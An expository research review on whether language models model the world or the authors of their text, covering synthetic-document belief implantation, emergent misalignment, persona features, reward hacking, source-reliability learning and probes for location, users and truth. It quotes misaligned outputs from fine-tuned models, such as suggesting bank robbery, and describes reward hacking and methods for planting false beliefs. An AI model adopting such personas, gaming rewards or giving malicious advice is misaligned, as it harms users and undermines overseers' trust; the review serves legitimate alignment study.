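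The researchers then asked the model which city and country City 50337 was in and what people there commonly ate. The model answered correctly more often than in a baseline that paired the same questions with the wrong labels. A network that had learned only which numbers tend to follow "City 50337" and "Sydney" would not be expected to connect the label with French food.

Treutlein and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is spread over many training documents and none of it appears in the prompt. When they instead put up to 200 of the sentences into the prompt and did not let the model reason in writing, it essentially failed, so it had probably worked out the location during training. The ability was unreliable, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

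Models can use the same ability to infer how a text was produced. In another task, each output came from one of two functions, such as subtracting 1 or multiplying by 3, and the model was not told that there were two. After training, it could often list both, so it had inferred a property of the source of its data. The model did not have to choose between modeling the world and modeling the author in either task, because the label was new and the sentences contained no mistakes apart from the noise.

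### Documents from a world with hotter ovens

False claims about familiar subjects do force that choice. Rowan Wang and others at Anthropic developed synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted and another model trains on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used this method to test how deeply a model can come to believe such a claim. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true, generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on those documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

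One of their 24 claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that merely repeats the number when asked has learned very little, so Slocum and colleagues tested three properties:

- **Generality.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
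- **Robustness.** They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They used probes to see whether the model's activations for the claim resembled its activations for true statements.

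Putting the claim in a persuasive prompt did well on generality, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Editing individual facts in the network's weights did poorly throughout. The models trained on documents used most claims in indirectly related tasks and defended them in debate.

The method's success depended on how plausible the claim was. As a strict test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model. They then looked for any single direction in its activations that separated the false claims from true statements, including ones on subjects the probe had not seen.

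| Kind of claim | Example | Could the probe detect the false claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | No |
| Plausible event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

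This is roughly the pattern that Bayes' rule suggests. Training on the obvious errors also produced inconsistent behaviour. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model that stored only one version of the law should give the same answer in both cases. The inconsistency might arise because the model learned that a certain kind of document assumes an inverse cube law, or because the training only partly overwrote its original knowledge.

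The probe is weaker evidence of disbelief than it seems, because it may partly detect unusual wording. Slocum and colleagues found that it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit the idea of a described world. But it also relied on features that track how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

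With the number of documents fixed, using more kinds of document barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones. This may be because varied documents look more like independent testimony, or it may be because they spell out more of the claim's consequences.

### Facts that hold after a tag

A network can also learn that a claim holds only in certain documents. Slocum and colleagues began each synthetic document with a fixed tag, partly to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, wanted the model to bring up the claim in such conversations, so they removed the tag, and the model then seemed to use the claim more freely.

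Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag that stated its fact. They then prompted the model with new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

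This model had learned a rule about documents, that whatever the tag states is true in the text that follows. Yet by one internal measure it treated the new facts much as it treated true ones. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, and found words such as "false" and "wrong" in its output far less often than for the original model. When challenged repeatedly, however, the model gave up the facts more readily than models trained on documents about one fact each.

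Those single-fact models instead became worse at classifying things such as Hogwarts or a made-up river as real or fictional, although their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests did not fall. The false fact about hotter ovens does not imply that Hogwarts exists, so this change cannot follow from its content. The network may have learned that its new documents present invented things as real. If so, even the method that produces the most convincing fact-like spread also teaches something about the source.

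### Wrong advice about cars

Jan Betley and colleagues found a much more dramatic kind of spread in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect with insecure code and with incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect.

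One model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. These suggestions fit a speaker who gives dangerous advice on purpose, and no false belief about cars would make them good ones.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the training, using a sparse autoencoder that had learned its features from pretraining text. Among its 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

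Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for inaccurate answers. A reward contains far less information than a set of example answers, so it could hardly have taught a villain's character in detail, but the model still became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". The researchers think the training drew on a representation the model already had.

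Later work supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the network before any harmful fine-tuning and compares its effects with those of randomly chosen parts of the same size. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced persona features in four open models to a sample of a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

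The spread of a trait to other subjects is also fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models showed a trait on the subject they were trained on and how often they showed it on others. The two rates were linearly related after a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. A line fitted to some models predicted a held-out model's rates well for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). This kind of regularity would follow from a single change in the speaker, but probably not from many separate false beliefs.

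*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning instead damages a network's ability to keep characters apart. If so, the Assistant's bad behaviour would not show that the network had switched to a different speaker. The paper suggests repeating the training with an added objective that keeps many other characters' answers unchanged. If the Assistant still became malicious, this damage would not be needed to explain the change.

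### Old names for birds

The training texts need not be harmful, and may even have been accurate in an earlier period. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a kind of bird with one of 208 obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took on a nineteenth-century persona in answers about other subjects, and that the effect was much weaker in open models.

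Clarke and colleagues got a strong effect in two small open models by adding a contrast to the training data. Requests from a user named Michael got outdated bird names, and requests from other users got names from the same book that are still current. After training on only the 600 outdated examples, the models gave Michael answers that sounded like the nineteenth century at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 current names for other users raised this to 72% and 77%, and answers to other users rarely changed. The outdated examples were the same in both cases, so what a network learns from a text depends on the rest of its training data. A network that sees only old names can fit them as part of the task of naming birds, but when only Michael gets them, it has to distinguish his conversations from the rest.

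This experiment fits both readings. The model might have described railways as new because it inferred a speaker from the nineteenth century, or because it inferred that the date is 1838, which would be a fact about the world. To tell which, a researcher could ask the model to write as a time traveller from the present, or as two people who disagree about the latest inventions. An inferred date should affect every character, while an inferred speaker should stop affecting the text when someone else starts talking.

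### Characters that resemble the Assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments in which the training texts were explicitly stories about people. In one, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 short stories in which one character asks another for help. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. The Assistant later gave harmful advice 16% of the time when an automated user insulted it in ordinary conversation, but never to users who stayed polite. After training on only the harmless stories, the rate with insulting users was below 1%.

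In another experiment, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described body language that suggested they disliked the work. After training, the Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often. No character had said or done anything that the Assistant could copy directly, so the network must have inferred the preference and applied it to a different speaker.

The Assistant took on more of a character's habits when the character resembled it. In one set of stories, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. With a system prompt to be unhelpful and dismissive, the model picked up more of the dismissive characters' habit. The Assistant also learned more from characters who had attended universities such as Yale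 and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters who had attended less prestigious ones.

These results do not clearly support either side. The network seems to have learned something like "helpful people talk about bees when told not to do something" and applied it to whichever helpful person it was writing as. People are part of the world, so this generalization belongs to a model of the world as well as a model of speakers. It does not look like an inference about the stories' author, who wrote both kinds of character.

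### Stating what the network still represents as false

If training on a surprising text must change either a network's picture of the world or its picture of the speaker, then the more the network accepts a false fact, the less its picture of the speaker should change. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none of which were harmful advice, sorted into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the lowest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might say it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. For mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, and over 60% were after training on the most extreme ones.

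They then trained models on 12 single false facts about recent events, each in two versions. For one version, the researchers told the model writing the training answers to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave it a description of a world in which the fact was true. They removed the instructions and the description before training, so only the answers differed. Both versions taught the model to state the false fact, but the version based on a coherent world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

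Results from a truth probe suggested an explanation. After training on the instructed version, models whose activations still favoured the true fact more strongly gave more misaligned answers (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Models that had come to represent the false fact as true changed least in other ways.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to an inconsistency between what a model says and what it represents. The author reading is more specific: someone who keeps asserting what they know to be false is a liar, and liars tend to have other bad traits. The traits that increased most in the models' activations were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. But the evidence is a correlation across a small number of facts. Even when two models retained the true fact equally, the one trained on answers from the coherent world was usually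 less misaligned, so something else about those answers mattered. Word counts alone could distinguish the two versions of the answers, and the difference in wording may itself have suggested different speakers.

Wang and colleagues' results also fit imperfectly, because subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which were not scored as misaligned. The sort of person who would write each kind of error may also matter. Subtly dangerous medical advice suggests malice, while telling people never to see a doctor can read as a joke.

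Teaching a model a different fact about bad behaviour does not necessarily change what it infers about people who behave that way. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the tests that decide its reward instead of solving the task. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned. In their experiments, a training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this case prevented this broader misalignment. They tried to get the same effect in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find vulnerabilities.

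The model passed the tests of belief depth. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. When the researchers instead used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, models that learned to hack adopted those opinions. The researchers attribute this difference to documents creating new associations more easily than they override old ones, at least at the scale they tried. A model can therefore pass tests of whether it believes a claim without changing its picture of the people who act on that claim.

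### Labels for reliable sources

The experiments so far ask what a network infers from texts whose source it has to guess. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, labelled the sources and checked whether a network learns more from the reliable one. They worked in two stages with a 2.8-billion-parameter model:

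1. The model trained on definitions, each of which linked a made-up alias to a famous person, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, with the same two strings but no questions or answers.

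In the second stage, training did not reward the model for treating the strings differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. But it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable string. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later texts, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. When the strings were mostly but not always accurate guides in the first stage, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the usually reliable string than on correct ones with the usually unreliable string.

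The researchers also added a third string, which the model had never seen, to some second-stage definitions. Unexpectedly, when they asked directly for the name of the person behind an alias, the model did better with the unfamiliar string than with the reliable one. They do not know why, but the model did better with the reliable string when they combined the two stages into one. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that the model gave one source more weight than the other, but not that it gave the reliable source more weight than an unfamiliar one.

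*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as inference to a hidden cause, in which the source's reliability explains why its definitions agree or disagree with other texts. On that interpretation, the network would have a small model of the author. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that the strings may have come to mean something like "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false", in which case the network would have learned two words rather than anyone's reliability. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two interpretations because each source had only one trait.

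Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect with realistic sources and found almost none. They saw no clear difference in how well the model learned the false claim when they replaced the people and institutions in their synthetic documents with famous or invented ones, or removed them. Llama 2, by contrast, had favoured the facts in newspaper-style biographies over those in novels. One possible reason is that the biographies contradicted each other, so the model had to favour one source, while the synthetic documents all agreed.

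*Alignment pretraining could backfire* predicts from the work on random strings that models will learn to recognize fabricated documents and learn less from them. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent and explicit, so their model does not seem to have discounted obvious fabrications very much. But it had no training in which such documents turned out to be wrong, and Krasheninnikov's model learned to tell its sources apart through that kind of training.

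## Places, dates and writers in a model's activations

Fine-tuning adds a little to what pretraining puts into a network. To find out what pretraining leaves there, researchers have probed large models for facts about the world, such as a city's location, and about people, such as a senator's politics or a user's age. Both kinds of probe work well, but they leave the same doubt about what the network has learned.

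### A map from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the base versions of Llama 2, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression from those activations to latitude and longitude. They repeated this for places in the United States and New York City and for three kinds of date. On names the regression had not seen, the R² values were:

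| What the probe predicts | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Location, worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Adding a question about the location to the prompt made almost no difference, so the network produces this information whenever it reads a name, even when the text doesn't require it.

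Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their result could arise even if the network contained only a label for each country. The regression is fitted to true coordinates, so it could produce the map by learning which coordinates go with each label. To test this, they refitted the probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing scores 50%. For the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16%. The predictions for the missing countries tended to be in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has its own map and that the probe memorizes how to convert that map into degrees.

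### Maps from counting words

Simple word counts also contain geographic information. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used counts of which words appear together in text to recover the relative locations of cities, and later researchers predicted coordinates from word embeddings. These embeddings give each word a fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that occur near it. Gurnee and Tegmark considered the correlations in this work weak and its samples, a few hundred famous cities, too small.

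In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested embeddings on the places and historical figures used by Gurnee and Tegmark. Averaging the embeddings of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz then used embeddings with a separate entry for each Wikipedia article, which distinguishes places or people that share a name. These reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for the smallest Llama 2 on the same items.

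These predictions often rely on ordinary words. Names of places further east have embeddings closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of places further west have embeddings closer to American universities. Together, such words sort places into regions, even though none of them specifies a longitude.

A probe can score very high just by sorting places into countries. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the Llama 2 probe's predictions correlated only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every representation did worse than a constant guess.

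Barenholtz rightly concludes that successful decoding cannot by itself distinguish a map from word associations, but one of the paper's analyses is more favourable to the network. Barenholtz removed everything in the Llama 2 activations that a place's country could predict linearly and fitted a new probe to the rest. The new probe's predictions correlated with position within a country at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the word embeddings could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain some information about where places lie within a country, which the original probe mostly missed. Better word embeddings might account for more of this information.

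Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts contain maps at all. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. Common embedding methods learn the main patterns in a table whose entries are approximately

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log [ Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) ]

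Suppose that for the names of months, each entry depends only on how far apart the two months are, so that January and February have the same value as June and July. The main patterns in such a table are sine and cosine waves, and month number m gets the coordinates

( cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12) )

These twelve points form a circle, which Karkada and colleagues found both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. Similar reasoning predicts that years form a rippled curve and that places have readable coordinates. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including those among musical chords.

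Karkada and colleagues then deleted every sentence that named two months. The circle survived in embeddings of moderate size, because the time of year also affects how often many other words appear. Words such as "snow" and "harvest" could place January and September even if no sentence mentioned both. So the word counts have a circular shape because the seasons are among the causes of the text. The co-occurrence objection shows that a network can acquire a rough map with very little computation, but not that the map is unrelated to the world.

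### Beakers and chests

A name's fixed associations help little when a text describes a new situation. In an example from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), the reader learns that a chest contains a key and then that "you" pick up the key. The reader has to infer that the chest is now empty.

Their main experiment used BART and T5, two older language models, and instructions for pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. A linear probe recovered the final contents of a beaker about 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a probe on a network with random weights and 63% for assuming that nothing had changed. The probe on the trained models recovered the contents of all the beakers at once in only 8% to 14% of cases.

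The intervention gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took two texts that began identically, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second drained. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first text. If the network used these activations to track the beakers, its next instructions should have suited two empty beakers, a situation that neither text described. The share of T5's next instructions that were possible with both beakers empty rose from 38% to 75%, and BART's rose from 20% to 58%.

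Later work suggests that networks use such information unevenly. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) used the beaker task again but tested models' predictions instead of their activations, and its results contradicted those of Li and colleagues. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), adding a direction for "right" or "above" to a model's activations changed the location it gave for an object. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports that edits to the middle layers shift a model's spatial answers. But the paper's probes reached an R² of only about 0.4, and it describes the spatial information as fragmented and only weakly connected to the model's decisions.

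### Who is writing, and to whom

Language models can also infer a lot about the people who wrote a text. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. This cost about a hundredth of what human investigators would. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test covered 520 hand-labelled profiles, and the best model was GPT-4.

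Some of these guesses need both kinds of knowledge. Someone who complains about a particular tram line probably lives in the city where it runs, but a model can infer the city only if it has learned where the line is. The test also shows only what a model can work out when asked, not whether it keeps track of a writer's income while predicting ordinary text.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a record in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, and trained linear probes on the resulting conversations. The best probes identified these attributes in 94% to 98% of new conversations.

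The researchers then changed the activations to imply a different kind of user and asked the model 30 questions per attribute. They used GPT-4 to identify which of two replies the model had written for, say, an adolescent and which for an older adult, and it was correct 93% to 100% of the time. In one example, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, it asserted that there were no direct flights.

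To train the reading probes, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot was about to name the user's attribute. Other probes, trained on the end of the user's own message, read the attributes slightly less accurately but changed the chatbot's replies more reliably. The network therefore may not use the clearest record of a user's age when it writes its answer. Because the users were invented, the probes may also have learned stereotypes of social groups, which would fit real members of those groups less well.

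Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied political slant in three chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They prompted the models for a statement by each of 552 American politicians and trained probes to predict a standard score of how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. The best probes had an R² of about 0.8. Without retraining, the same probes ranked 400 news outlets from left to right, and these rankings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.80.

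A senator's voting record is a fact about the world, though, and the prompts named the senator. A network could store that record the same way as a city's location, without using it to decide how a speaker would write. The essays that Kim and colleagues generated are better evidence of an author model. Their prompts named an issue, such as immigration, but no writer. Adding the conservative direction to the activations made the essays more conservative, and subtracting it made them more liberal. The correlation between the strength of the edit and the slant of the essay was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models.

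An assumed speaker also affects how a model represents ordinary words. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that asking models to adopt a liberal or conservative viewpoint changes how their representations of common English words relate to one another. Representations that fit the viewpoint form after about the middle layer.

The co-occurrence objection applies to people as well as places. Barenholtz averaged the word embeddings in stories about characters who felt one of twelve emotions. Another language model had written the stories, with instructions never to name the emotion. A simple classifier could still tell each emotion from the rest (scoring 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance), because stories about the same emotion share vocabulary. A politician's name presumably also appears near the words of a party.

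### Telling a map of places from a map of what people write

An edit shows that a network uses a representation, but not what the representation is of. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that if text mirrors the world, a network that mirrors text will also mirror the world as a side effect. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. On Williams's account, what a state represents depends on which resemblance explains the system's success, and success in pretraining means predicting a probable continuation, even a false one. A resemblance to the world could still be part of the explanation if it allows the network to predict the text.

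Researchers can look for cases where people's impressions of the world are wrong. Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles. Many people assume the opposite because Nevada is east of California, and a network that placed every city at the centre of its state would make the same error. If a probe fitted to other cities placed Reno west of Los Angeles, neither state labels nor the common impression could explain the result. A good test would need many such pairs, since a model may have read about this one as a curiosity.

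Leaving items out of the probe's training helps only if it also removes the associations from which the probe could infer the answer. When researchers leave out random cities, the probe can still learn from neighbouring cities with the same language and currency. Leaving out a whole continent removes most of these associations, but then failure is hard to interpret. If a network stores coordinates as waves, as Karkada and colleagues predict, a linear probe fitted to four continents could misplace cities on the fifth even if the network's map were accurate. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) instead fits flexible curves to Gurnee and Tegmark's dates and American places, which may make such tests fairer.

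The most informative edits affect more than the edited property. In *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023), moving a small model's representation of a city closer to its true coordinates made the model better at naming the city's country, and moving it further away made the model worse. But coordinates nearly determine the country, so the edit may only have strengthened or weakened a country label. Gurnee and Tegmark set a single location-tracking neuron to zero and looked for words in Wikipedia articles that the model then predicted much less well. The ten worst-affected predictions were all about climate, mostly codes for types of tropical weather. One would expect this effect if the model had a map, but ten examples from one neuron are limited evidence. A stricter test would shift the model's representation of a city's longitude, keeping the city within its country, and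 check whether the model's answers about sunrise and nearby towns changed to match.

Researchers could also edit a model's representation of a person and measure whether its representation of the world changes. In the Hawaii example, Chen and colleagues compared only the replies, so the edit may have changed the model's representation of the flights or only its reply to that user.

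## Truth and the speaker's opinion in a model's activations

A probe for truth could help to settle cases like the flights to Hawaii. Researchers have built several such probes. But most true statements are also ones people believe, so a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting somebody's opinion rather than truth.

### A reporter for the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out this problem with the story of the diamond, the vault and the security camera. They argue that if a network correctly predicts what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, something inside the network must reflect the tampering. The owners would like to get at this latent knowledge, so they train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions using the network's internal computations. They can train it only on scenes where people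 know what happened. At least two very different reporters would answer perfectly there:

- A **direct translator** puts the network's own picture of the scene into words. If the network keeps track of what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the thief's bag".
- A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe, and answers with that.

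Training cannot separate these reporters, because they give the same answers on the training scenes and so have the same loss. Their answers differ only on scenes that would fool a person. If the people who label the training scenes make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

The direct translator reads the state of the world, and the human simulator reads an observer's opinion of it.

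### Contrast-consistent search

One way to avoid copying human mistakes is to train a probe without any human answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a property of the activations that behaves as truth should when a statement is negated.

For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then adjust a linear probe, which gives each text a probability p of being true, to minimize the average of

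L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ is the "No" text. The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives 0.5 to both avoids the first penalty but has a loss of 0.25 from the second. The formula does not use the correct answer to whether cats are mammals.

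The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten question sets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with wrongly answered questions, which should lead a model to imitate a careless source. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%, so the right answers could still be read from its activations even though its output got worse.

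The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives every true statement 0 and every false one 1 has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse, much as honest authors and inverting authors produce the same library. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that sentences joined by "and" could identify the "true" end without labels, presumably because such a sentence is true only when both parts are.

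### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method has a much bigger gap. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question q, such as whether it mentions an animal, and set

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Both terms of the loss are then zero, so the loss cannot favour truth over any other property. Which property the probe finds depends on which is easiest to find.

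To see what the probes detected in practice, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". The researchers then replaced these words with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. They chose at random whether Alice thought the review was positive. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review.

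This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, so the probe may have detected only whether the two words matched. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. Alice classified texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not state her opinion of the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given and the rest gave the correct one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

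These results show that contrast-consistent search does not reliably find truth, but they do not show that information about the truth was missing from the network's activations. In the film experiment, the activations were grouped by Alice's opinion and, within those groups, by the tone of the review. A probe trained with the correct answers worked well throughout.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency tests would help, because a character's beliefs can be consistent too. They expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps predict text. Zhu and colleagues report direct evidence for part of this in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). Their linear probes could read both the model's own beliefs and those of other agents.

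### The word "not"

Probes trained on labelled statements can fail in a different way, by misjudging negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject they had not seen. On versions of these facts negated with "not", their accuracy was only 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%. Contrast-consistent search did no better than 57%, usually because its probes had learned to detect the negation.

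Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had found a property that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in general. They list properties that would pass the same tests, including being true and commonly believed, being true or asserted in textbooks, and being what some particular person believes. More data would not rule all of these out, because researchers can only use statements whose truth they are sure of, which tend to be generally accepted. Labels can also contain popular errors. One widely used set of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable.

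Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler and more varied statements. Some said that a city was in a certain country, some gave the meaning of a Spanish word, and some compared two numbers. Many also had a negated version. For each set, the researchers calculated the average activations for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

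This vector is a truth direction. A statement's position along it gives a truth score.

The negated statements also help separate truth from the probability of the text. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth was strongly correlated with the log probability that Llama 2 gave the sentence (r = 0.85). For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both kinds of sentence must therefore depend on something besides the probability of the text.

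The largest model came closest to having a single truth direction. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent features such as how closely two words are associated, like "Beijing" and "China", which tracks truth only in some sentences.

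They also found that the network uses this information. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced some activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true", even though the prompt still contained "Chicago". In other experiments, shifting activations along truth directions led models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

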